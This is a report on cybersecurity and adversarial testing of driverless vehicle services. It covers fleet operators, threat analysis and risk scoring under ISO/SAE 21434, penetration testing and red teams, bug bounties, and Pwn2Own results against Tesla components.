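# Cybersecurity and adversarial testing of self-driving vehicles at large developers

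## What a driverless service consists of and what can be turned against it

A driverless service carries passengers or freight in vehicles driven by an automated driving system (ADS) instead of a human. The ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Companies sell rides in these vehicles in more than a dozen American cities and several Chinese ones, and a few companies use them to haul freight. They have to test how their vehicles respond to people who try to break into them, fool their sensors or get in their way. This work is called cybersecurity testing and adversarial testing.

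A driverless service consists of cars, wireless links, servers, a phone app, depots, and remote staff who give advice when a car cannot work out how to proceed. An attacker may start from any of these.

### Who operates driverless vehicles

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. Its recalls give the best count, because a company has to tell the US regulator how many vehicles a defect affects. A June recall covered over 3,800 vehicles, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. By 30 November the number had reached 4,488, which was all of the company's driverless vehicles according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo also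 wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. That target looks out of reach, because Waymo added fewer than 700 vehicles between June and the end of November.

Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to give a newer figure for California alone of 1,528,823 rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. With Phoenix, Austin, Miami and other cities included, the national total has very likely passed 400,000. Sources disagree on the number of places Waymo serves. Hong counts 15 cities, while *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13 operating areas, possibly because they draw the boundaries between metropolitan areas differently.

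Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon company, also run robotaxis in the United States. Hively (2026) reported in September, in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, that both were expanding. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, at first with employees riding along. Its cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry lidar and radar. Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel and had a few hundred at the end of 2025. Aurora runs trucks, and its senior vice president, Interiano (2026), told a US senator in February, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that the company staffs its driverless operations day and night.

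The main Chinese operators are Baidu (which runs Apollo Go), Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in late October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis around the start of 2026. Those figures are about a year old and give only a rough idea of size.

### From sensor to server

Waymo's safety report (2020) is still a clear guide to the parts of a driverless service. The company has since changed its hardware, but it uses the same types of sensors.

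Cameras supply colour, which the car needs for traffic lights, construction zones and the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. Lidar measures distance by sending out millions of laser pulses a second and timing their return. A pulse that returns after two millionths of a second has travelled 600 metres, so the object is 300 metres away, about as far as Waymo's sensors reached in 2020. Radar uses radio waves to measure the position and speed of other road users, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Microphones pick up sirens.

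The car also has to work out where it is. Waymo's staff first build a detailed three-dimensional map that includes kerbs, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs, and the car finds its position by matching live sensor data against the map rather than relying on GPS. An inertial measurement unit, a module of accelerometers and gyroscopes, keeps the estimate accurate if a sensor drops out. A false GPS signal should therefore affect a Waymo less than a vehicle that navigates mainly by satellite, while tampering with the map should affect it more.

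All of this feeds the onboard computer, where the driving software works in three stages:

- Perception picks out objects, labels them, and estimates their speed and heading.
- Behaviour prediction works out the paths each of them might take.
- The planner chooses the car's own path, speed and steering.

Electronic control units, which are small dedicated computers, then turn the planner's output into wheel angle and brake pressure. In many cars these units will act on any correctly formatted command, so an attacker who reaches the internal network may not need to defeat the driving software. Waymo says its cars have a secondary computer that can stop the car if the main one fails, as well as backup steering and braking.

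The remaining parts are outside the vehicle or connect it to the outside. New driving software and maps arrive over the air, by wireless link. The update system is probably the most valuable single target in the service, because anyone who could send the cars an update they accepted as genuine could change how the whole fleet drives. The usual defence is a cryptographic signature, which the car checks before it installs anything.

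The rider's app is a lesser target. A stolen account exposes one person's trips, though a flaw in the app's servers could expose everyone's. Depot staff, who charge, clean and repair the cars, have hours of physical access to hardware that a stranger on the street sees for a few seconds.

Another component is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the ADS while the ADS keeps control of the vehicle. Remote driving, in which the distant person moves the vehicle directly, would let an intruder do far more. Interiano states that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can remotely steer, brake or accelerate its trucks. This is the company's description of its own design, and testing is needed to show whether the design withstands attack. Waymo uses remote assistance often. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote team helped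 a car, or about one every 206 miles.

### Level 4, the operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, and a human watches the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits and, if something fails, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without relying on a human to step in. A Level 5 system does the same without those limits.

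The services in this report aim for Level 4. Waymo tested a Level 3 system on freeways in 2012 and found that drivers trusted it too much and did not watch the road carefully enough to take control when needed. The company gives this as an important reason for removing the human driver altogether.

A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed it for. An ODD can shrink as well as grow. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones, which the department described as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order applied only in California, but Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A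 Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then also took its driverless service off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while continuing rides on surface streets and freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle brings itself to when it cannot continue its trip safely. The stopping place matters because a truck stopped in a live freeway lane is still a hazard. Interiano writes that if an Aurora truck requests remote assistance and gets no response, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

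An attacker can also try to trigger a safe stop. Doing this to one car would inconvenience its passenger, but doing it to a thousand cars at once could block a city's streets, even if every car behaved exactly as its designers intended.

### Safety and security

In this field, safety means preventing harm from faults and accidents, and security means preventing deliberate harm. A car that fails to brake does the same damage whatever the cause, but safety and security call for different reasoning. In its 2020 report, Waymo divided its safety programme into five areas (driving behaviour, system faults, crash protection, interactions with passengers, and physical hazards such as those from the car's electrical system) and put cybersecurity under a separate heading.

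Past records are more useful for predicting collisions than break-ins. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact however slight, and Hubbard puts the rate at 6.0 per million miles. That rate helps predict the next quarter's because the traffic will be much the same. Break-ins have no comparable rate. A fleet that has never had one may have good defences, or it may not yet have attracted a capable attacker.

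Backups also lose some of their value against an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a main computer and its backup each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion (1/100,000 × 1/100,000). That calculation no longer applies if both machines share a flaw, because an attacker who finds it can make them fail together.

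The fallback to a safe stop has a similar weakness, because it depends on the car detecting a problem. An attack that deceives the camera produces a clean image, without the missing or garbled data that a broken camera tends to produce, and the software may misread that image with high confidence and drive on.

Finally, a software flaw can affect a whole fleet, whereas a bad human driver is a danger in only one car at a time. The November recall covered every driverless car Waymo had. A single software update can reach them all, which makes repairs easier, but an exploitable flaw could also be present in more than 4,000 vehicles.

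### Four meanings of "adversarial"

People in the industry use "adversarial" to mean four different things, and a company that has tested thoroughly for one may have done little about the others.

**Breaking into computers or networks.** In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee's internet-connected entertainment system to take over functions including its transmission and brakes from miles away. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had a human driver, who could at least try to steer to the roadside. Developers first look for such weaknesses with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which lists possible attacks and rates each by its feasibility and the harm it could do. They then use penetration testing, in which testers are authorised to try to break in. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, may try to combine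 several small flaws into a serious one.

**Deceiving sensors.** An attacker can change what a vehicle's sensors pick up without breaking into its computers. In a well-known 2018 experiment, researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed limit sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that a trained model misreads it. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and it used only camera images. A car with the stop sign already in its map has a second source to check against, so results of this kind do not carry over directly to a Waymo. Attackers can also use spoofing, which means sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. The appropriate test presents altered objects and false signals to the complete vehicle, on a bench or a closed track, and measures what the vehicle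 does as well as what one camera model outputs.

**Hostile people around the car.** In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. Most hostility is milder. A driverless car has to yield to anyone in its path, so a person can hold it in place by standing there, and no software patch can safely change that. There may also be nobody inside to call for help. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Developers can stage such encounters on a closed course with staff playing the aggressors. They also need drills for people such as remote assistants, rider support staff and the police, who handle much of the response.

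The freeway incidents are cases of difficult traffic in which nobody was trying to trick the cars. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, as Potter describes. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with the company's record. It had paused freeway rides over the same problem in May, and in June it told the federal regulator about more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed work zones.

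Developers test for this with simulation, closed-course trials and supervised road driving. In simulation, they often have an algorithm choose the movements of cars and pedestrians to make the driving software fail, which is why the testing is called adversarial. In adversarial training, they then train the software on the situations in which it failed.

The same weakness can fall under more than one heading. A lane that road workers have closed with cones produces much the same sensor data as one that a prankster has closed with stolen cones, and one software improvement may deal with both. The prankster, however, can choose the place and time, and can come back the next night if it worked.

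## How developers rate cyber threats

A company with thousands of driverless cars cannot test every attack on every part of its service, so it has to decide which attacks to address first. The car industry usually does this with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and SAE International published jointly in 2021. Where UN Regulation 155 applies, new vehicle types need a risk assessment to be approved. Companies can also have their conformity to ISO/SAE 21434 certified. Neither the regulation nor the standard prescribes a scoring method.

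The ISO/SAE standard *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles. Systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, are not in its scope, though developers may consider them. Developers analyse one "item" at a time, meaning the components behind a single vehicle function such as braking. This suits a carmaker that sells its cars to other people. A robotaxi company also runs the servers and organises the staff who support the cars remotely, and it could follow the standard correctly without rating the threats involving either.

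### The seven steps

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a blocked lane and requested help, and somebody sends it a forged suggestion through a remote-assistance console. Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, list the seven activities of a TARA. For the forged suggestion they would run roughly as follows:

1. Identify the assets. An asset is something of value with a property worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here it is the suggestion, and the property is its integrity. Analysts also write down damage scenarios, which are harmful outcomes for a road user. In this case, the car follows the suggestion into oncoming traffic.
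2. Identify threat scenarios, the possible causes of that damage. The car accepts a suggestion that no honest assistant sent.
3. Rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The categories are safety, finance, operation and privacy. A crash with fatal injuries is severe.
4. Trace the attack paths, the sequences of actions that would bring the threat about. One path begins with an outsider breaking into a server, another with an employee logging in as usual.
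5. Rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Choose a treatment. The company can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with security controls, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it.

*Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) says that in practice companies choose to reduce any risk rated medium or above. They set a goal, such as protecting the integrity of a controller's firmware, then derive specific requirements from it, such as a secure boot process that checks the firmware at start-up.

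### How the points add up

The standard's annexes contain three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one adds up points for the effort an attack takes, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. Breier and Hou (2026) reproduce the values in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The last two columns apply them to two imagined senders of the forged suggestion.

| Factor | Levels and points | Outsider | Insider |
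|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 |
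| Total | | 38 | 8 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Copies of the table vary slightly. Xie and Wang give four points for anything up to three months, while Breier and Hou set that limit at one month, but both senders end up in the same band either way.

The next step is to look up the risk value. Merola and colleagues reprint the standard's example matrix:

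| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Risk can also be calculated with an example formula, R = 1 + I × F, where R is the risk value and I and F are numerical ratings of impact and feasibility. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula. Its results imply that I × F is 4 for a severe, highly feasible attack and 2 for a severe attack of low feasibility, which gives risks of 5 and 3, the same as in the matrix. The two methods can give different results when feasibility is very low. If very low feasibility counts as zero, the formula gives a risk of 1 regardless of impact, whereas the matrix gives 2 for a severe impact.

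### The same message from two senders

The outsider in the example is an expert who needs up to six months, confidential knowledge and specialised equipment. This adds up to 38 points, so feasibility is very low, and the matrix gives a risk of 2 even if the impact is severe (or 1 by the formula, on the assumption just described). The insider has valid credentials and needs up to a week and standard equipment. This adds up to 8 points, so feasibility is high and the risk is 5. Both send the same message to the same car, and it responds the same way, so the ratings differ only because of the assumed attacker.

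It is realistic to assume that an attacker may be an insider. *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments* (Fowler and Maple, 2022) lists 27 real-world vehicle cyber incidents over 25 years, including a 2010 case in which a former employee could remotely disable vehicles or sound their horns. A malicious remote assistant would also have frequent opportunities to attack, since Waymo's remote team helped cars in California about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026.

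When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example rule is to use the most feasible one. A TARA therefore rates the forged suggestion 5 if it lists both the insider and the outsider as possible senders, but 2 if it lists only the outsider, and the calculation would not reveal the omission. The list may also need to include an outsider who tricks an assistant into giving up a password and then has much the same access as the insider.

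The rating can depend as much on the method as on the attacker. One of the standard's simpler alternatives bases feasibility only on where the attack comes from, rating network attacks high and attacks that need physical access very low. Under this method, the outsider also gets a 5 because the attack comes over a network.

Whether the impact is severe depends on the car. An ADS that checks each suggestion against its own sensors may refuse to drive into oncoming traffic. If the worst suggestion it would accept leads to light injuries, the impact is moderate and the insider's risk drops from 5 to 3. Aurora's statement that nobody can remotely steer its trucks also concerns how much damage a successful intruder could do. A stronger login would make the outsider's task harder but would not change the insider's 8 points.

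Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in attacks on hardware. They scored an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip its check of start-up or update software, assuming a chip without specific protection. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker to work out the method. Once somebody has published the method, an attack on the same chip scores 11 (high feasibility) for a person with a spare unit and no time limit, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee and 21 (low) for a stranger with brief access to the car. At a robotaxi company, depot staff are the equivalent of the workshop employee.

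Feasibility ratings can also give too much credit for secrecy. In a simulated lane-keeping system, ud din and Ahmed compared an attacker who had the confidential design data with one who had only recorded the vehicle's normal internal traffic. The first attack scored 21 (low feasibility) and the second scored 8 (high feasibility). Both pushed the vehicle about 1.25 metres off course, so keeping the design data secret would not have prevented the attack. Breier and Hou would treat knowledge of the system as public unless the developer has evidence that an attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from a spare unit.

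Industry practitioners have criticized the points method too. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that its results are inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" in very different ways. The rating bands are also uneven. If the outsider did the job in one month instead of six, the score would fall by 13 points to 25, and feasibility would still be very low. Yet a single point can separate high from medium.

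Merola and colleagues propose using fuzzy logic to smooth such jumps, including the one between 13 and 14. A score near a boundary then belongs partly to both bands, and the result is a value on a continuous scale with an indication of its spread. Their results agreed with the ordinary method on a case from the standard. Fuzzy logic would not help a team that had failed to consider insider attackers.

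### Attacks on a whole fleet

ISO/SAE define a damage scenario as a consequence involving "a vehicle or vehicle function" and affecting a road user. The four impact levels do not depend on the number of vehicles affected. A forged suggestion that kills one person already gets the highest level, severe, so a malicious update that sent every car in Waymo's fleet through red lights could not be rated higher.

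An attack that stops every car without injuring anyone is harder to rate. Pickford et al., in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, take the highest rating in any of the four categories as the overall impact. Their examples of severe operational damage include a vehicle that does not work, so the overall impact is severe. Xie and Wang instead add up points across the categories, with 1,000 for severe harm to safety and 100 for severe harm to operation, and a total of 100 counts as major. If the attack is highly feasible, its risk is 5 under the first method and 4 under the second. The number of streets the cars block does not affect either rating.

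Fowler and Maple suggest treating the number of affected vehicles as a separate impact factor. On their example scale, derived from British registrations, a million or more vehicles is severe, 300,000 to a million is major, 25,000 to 300,000 is moderate, and fewer than 25,000 is negligible. Waymo's entire fleet would be negligible on this scale, and so would the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027. Fowler and Maple acknowledge that the thresholds would differ between countries and that other factors, such as the safety rating, could still raise the overall risk. A driverless service probably needs a different measure, such as the number of affected cars in one city, because a thousand cars stopped in San Francisco are a bigger problem than a thousand spread across Britain.

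Breier and Hou's scheme changes the evidence a developer needs but not the risk value. An attack has "extended" leverage if it compromises something that many units share, such as a common key; makes it possible to attack other vehicles without physical access; or defeats a control on which other controls depend, such as the check on software updates. If such an attack would have a major or severe impact, the developer must show by testing that the hardware resists it. Until the test results are in, the developer cannot count that resistance in the rating.

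The proposal addresses a real gap. The method that considers only where an attack comes from gives a fleet-wide key behind an open debug port the same rating as a key inside a properly evaluated security chip, because both need physical access. Of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. However, their scheme covers only attacks with a hardware step, and they have tried it on a reference design and those ten attacks, not on an operating fleet. The leverage test would also apply easily to a remote-assistance server that every car relies on. It also points to giving each vehicle its own key as a remedy, so that a stolen key opens only one car.

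### Flaws in trained models

An altered stop sign is hard to fit into a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) because no one has broken into any system and every message inside the car is genuine. Analysts can still treat the camera's reading of the sign as an asset whose integrity needs protecting, but only if they think to include it.

An attack that uses a sign to fool a car may look easy when developers score its feasibility. If a proficient person (3) follows a published method for a week (1), with public knowledge (0), ordinary equipment (0) and an easy opportunity (1), the total is 5, which is high feasibility. The five factors don't directly measure how often the attack works. A sign with a 1% chance of fooling each passing car has an 87% chance of fooling at least one of 200 cars, if the chances are independent. In practice they would not be, because the cars run the same software,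 and a sign that fools one may well fool the next.

Schröder and Breier, whose work Breier and Hou summarise, measured damage and effort separately for attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving. They concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort. Separate indicators would give developers more information, but the standard's matrix accepts only one feasibility rating, so someone would still have to combine the indicators into one rating before using it.

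The ordinary rating also leaves out how easily an attack can be detected. In a simulation, ud din and Ahmed fed a small electric vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour false readings of its position in the lane. The vehicle spent about nine seconds outside the lane, and none of the seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples. A crude attack with random values set off the best monitor on 99.9% of samples. Both attacks have a risk of 5 under the standard.

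Their proposed formula multiplies impact and feasibility by the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. This leaves the stealthy attack with a risk of 4.91 and lowers the crude attack's risk to 1.01. Giving more weight to undetected attacks makes sense for deceived cameras, because an altered sign may not set off any alarm. But the formula lowers the crude attack's risk too much. In the same simulation, that attack threw the vehicle almost 25 metres off course, and the alarms did not prevent it. An alarm reduces the risk only if the car responds usefully and in time, which the formula assumes.

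### Waymo's cybersecurity criterion

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) outlines the twelve criteria the company uses to approve a new version of its ADS, one of which is cybersecurity. The cybersecurity criterion resembles the standard's matrix in that Waymo's staff weigh the possibility that an attack succeeds, judged by how difficult it would be to develop and carry out, against the severity of the consequences. Severity includes effects on the current operation and the company as well as on the public, so a fleet-wide stoppage could count for more here than under the standard's definition of damage.

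Waymo's staff may also consider how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, when they have information about that. ISO/SAE 21434 defines risk by feasibility and impact alone, so an attack that nobody has a motive to attempt can still get a risk value of 5. Considering likelihood could lower the priority of such attacks and raise the priority of attacks on a well-known fleet that has already drawn hostile crowds. It could also do harm if staff took a lack of known attackers as a sign of safety, which Waymo's published wording does not rule out.

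Favarò and colleagues leave numerical targets out of the paper for all twelve criteria, including this one, and argue that industry and regulators should first discuss which measures to use. Waymo has good reason to keep particular weaknesses secret, but publishing a rule such as "no release with an untreated risk of 4 or 5" would not help an attacker. Outsiders currently cannot tell what Waymo means by a "substantial" risk. Such a risk does not necessarily have to be fixed before launch, since the prescribed response can be mitigation, referral or escalation. Waymo judges the twelve criteria together, and none automatically takes precedence, although single events have blocked deployments in the past.

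The paper also divides the service into three layers. The architectural layer contains the vehicle, sensors, computers and their interfaces, the behavioural layer is the driving, and the operational layer includes depots and remote assistance. Favarò and colleagues map cybersecurity to the architectural layer alone. But a malicious remote assistant who logs in normally and sends a bad suggestion belongs to the operational layer, and an altered sign that a car misreads affects the behavioural layer.

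Waymo's assessment may be broader than this label suggests. The criterion refers to vulnerabilities in "the Service", which includes more than the vehicle, and the company's system safety criterion covers all three layers. But the system safety criterion deals with malfunctions, design shortcomings and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is not obvious that a hostile employee falls under any of these.

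Another gap is that the cybersecurity criterion applies only to risks Waymo has already identified. It does not measure how thoroughly the company has searched, whereas the criterion for high-severity driving situations considers how quickly staff are still discovering new ones. A developer that searched badly would find few vulnerabilities and could meet a criterion worded like this one with very little work.

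## How developers search for security flaws in their vehicles

A risk rating can cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Developers therefore also have people attack their vehicles, through penetration tests, red teams, bug bounties (payment for reported flaws) and hacking contests. Companies seldom publish the findings of penetration tests and red teams, so most public evidence comes from bounties and contests, and most of it concerns Tesla.

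### How a penetration test runs

Before a test begins, the developer and the testers agree on which computers, apps and servers the testers may attack, on what dates, and when they must stop. The testers need this permission in writing, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. A robotaxi company cannot give permission for everything its cars rely on. A phone company owns the mobile network, and suppliers may own the software in some control units. The developer has to get their consent or leave those parts out of the test, even though a real attacker could still target them.

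The developer also decides how much help to give the testers. In a "black-box" test, they get the vehicle and little else, as an outsider would. In a "white-box" test, they also get source code, wiring diagrams and sometimes working passwords. A two-week black-box test can end before the testers have worked out how the hardware fits together, whereas a patient attacker might spend six months on it. White-box tests usually find more flaws for the money, but they reveal less about how hard it would be for an outsider to find and exploit those flaws.

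Much of the work takes place on a test bench, where the car's computers are wired together and receive recorded or simulated sensor data. Testers can send them millions of malformed messages (a technique called fuzzing), crash them, restart them or take a chip off the board without endangering anyone. But a bench has no real brakes, and the computers may not respond to a fault as they would in a complete car.

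The team therefore tests its most promising findings on a whole vehicle. Testers may start with the car's wheels off the ground, then run it slowly on a closed track with a safety driver, whose emergency stop does not depend on the computers under attack. They learn whether a flaw in a component such as the entertainment screen lets them reach the steering, and whether the ADS notices and brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

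The testers then report each flaw, the steps that reproduce it and the harm it could do, including when combined with other minor flaws. After the developer's engineers fix the flaws, the testers repeat the original attacks and try variations, because a patch sometimes blocks one attack but not a similar one. If a supplier needs months to fix its part, the developer may have to switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

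A short list of findings may mean that the car is secure or that the testers missed a lot. Developers can get a rough idea of which is true by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about a third of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 18 (12 + 10 − 4), leaving about 12 unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

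### Red teams, bounties and contests

Penetration testers try to find as many flaws as they can in the parts they have agreed to test. A red team starts with a goal, such as getting a car to accept a forged suggestion, and chooses how to reach it. It might, for example, phone an employee and persuade them to reveal a password. Usually only a few managers know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the security staff notice the attack. A red team is a poor substitute for a penetration test because it may get in through the first weak point it finds and never look for others.

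A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for each flaw they report in a list of products they may examine. The company can't tell how hard anyone has looked for flaws.

Contest organisers fix the targets, prizes and dates in advance. The main contest for cars is Pwn2Own Automotive, which the security company Trend Micro has held in Tokyo every January since 2024 through its Zero Day Initiative. Its rules are a public example of a test scope. Under the 2026 rules, entrants attacked bench units of a Tesla Model 3 or Model Y instead of complete cars. USB attacks had to use a port that passengers would normally plug into, and methods that copy or relay a key's signal did not count. The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) warned that even for bench tests, entrants might need a radio-shielded enclosure to avoid interfering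 with passing cars.

Each entrant had three attempts of ten minutes. This limit is a poor guide to difficulty because it covers only the time to run a finished attack, and preparing one can take months. At an earlier Pwn2Own, in 2023, a team from the French security company Synacktiv broke into a Model 3 in under two minutes using an attack it had already prepared, according to Dark Reading's *Pwn2Own 2024* (2024).

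Contests also show that flaws can survive repeated searching. By the last day of the 2026 event, several teams had already broken into the same home charger, the Grizzl-E Smart 40A. That day, one team attacked it with two flaws that earlier entrants had used, and another team found a new flaw, according to Childs (2026) in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. Across all targets, entrants demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws and won $1,047,000. Most of the flaws were in chargers and in entertainment systems that owners fit to existing cars.

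### What Waymo and Aurora have published

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's security process in general terms. Waymo considers threats ranging from remote attacks on the whole fleet to physical attacks on one vehicle. Its staff look at the points where somebody inside or outside the car could gain access to the automated driving system, then limit the number of those points and what each can do. They also work with the carmakers that supply the base vehicles and review new software before release. The paper's cybersecurity section does not mention penetration tests.

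Waymo does some security testing. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the company identifies vulnerabilities, assesses the risks and does "a pretty extensive evaluation of cybersecurity", according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), a transcript of the hearing. He did not say who does the testing, how often they do it or what they have found.

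Peña's main example was isolation. Waymo says it designs the computers that determine the car's movements, along with the onboard maps, to be protected from wireless connections. New driving software and maps still reach the cars over the air, so some path exists. Presumably it is narrow, and the car checks whatever comes through. A good penetration test would concentrate on that check, but Waymo has not published the results of such a test.

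Waymo also says it has several ways to detect anomalous behaviour in its vehicles. If there is any sign that someone has tried to impair a car's security, staff across the company assess the impact, contain the problem, restore normal operation and fix the cause. The company belongs to the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), through which carmakers and suppliers warn one another about threats. This helps when several companies buy the same component, since one member's discovery can prompt the others to check theirs. Outsiders cannot tell from membership alone how much Waymo shares or how quickly it acts on a warning.

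Outsiders can earn money through Google and Alphabet's bounty programme for reporting flaws in some of Waymo's online services. But Waymo excludes research on its vehicles and driving system, so a flaw that let someone operate the brakes would not earn a reward. Waymo also warns riders and their guests that tampering with a car or trying to bypass its security controls may lead to legal action.

Aurora (2025) gives more detail about its defences in "Aurora's approach to cybersecurity for autonomous trucking", an interview with its chief information security officer, Brett Wahlin. The company uses cryptography to check that hardware and software components are genuine, and it restricts who can launch a truck in driverless mode. It has also connected intrusion detection to the truck's fault handling, so the truck pulls over if the system detects a serious enough threat.

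Testers should check that connection by trying to get past the detector unnoticed, as the stealthy attack did in ud din and Ahmed's simulation, and by trying to set it off on purpose, since anyone who managed that could stop trucks at will. Wahlin speaks of working with outside security experts but does not mention penetration tests or a bug bounty. An Aurora job advertisement describes staff who carry out security assessments, code reviews and vulnerability testing, so the company evidently does some of this work itself.

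Motional (2022), a driverless-car developer that Hyundai controls, described publishing its cybersecurity approach as a "unique step". Waymo had published an outline of its approach two years earlier. Both companies have described how they think about security, which is easier than showing that their cars withstood an attack.

### Tesla's signed updates and paid hackers

Tesla has allowed outsiders to do much more. It started its bounty programme in 2014. David Lau, then its vice president of vehicle software, described the programme as the first to include a connected consumer vehicle. Tesla raised the maximum payment for a flaw to $15,000 in 2018. The programme also covers some of the company's internal systems. In *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program*, Curry describes finding a flaw in a dashboard that Tesla's support staff used. The flaw exposed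 current information about Curry's car, including its speed.

Tesla has also been a Pwn2Own partner since 2019. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, told the senators that Tesla pays people at hacking events to try to get into its cars and is the only carmaker to do so. Tesla was the only carmaker among the partners of the 2026 contest.

Moravy's other main example was how Tesla approves firmware, the software that runs on a car's control units. Before a car installs an update, it checks a signature that the developer normally creates with a secret key. Moravy said that at Tesla two people must sign, each with their own key. One bribed employee or stolen key should therefore not be enough to send malicious software to the fleet.

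This is a sensible defence, but the two keys offer little extra protection if both are on a server that one administrator controls. The car also needs to check the firmware's version, because if it checks only the signature, it might accept an old version that is genuine but contains flaws Tesla has since repaired. Signing does not protect against flaws in the approved software.

Moravy also said that the controls for going, stopping and steering are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Tesla's 2018 over-the-air update to the Model 3's brake software, which shortened the car's stopping distance. As with Waymo, the claim makes more sense if it means that only approved software can reach that layer from outside.

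### Which Tesla components fell at Pwn2Own

The table lists Tesla's results at the three Tokyo contests, along with one from a sister event in Vancouver.

| Contest | What fell | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, January 2024 | Modem, through three flaws | $100,000 |
| Tokyo, January 2024 | Infotainment system, through two flaws | $100,000 |
| Vancouver, March 2024 | Control unit for locks, keys and tyre sensors | $200,000 and a car |
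| Tokyo, January 2025 | Wall Connector home charger, several entries | $129,500 in total on day two |
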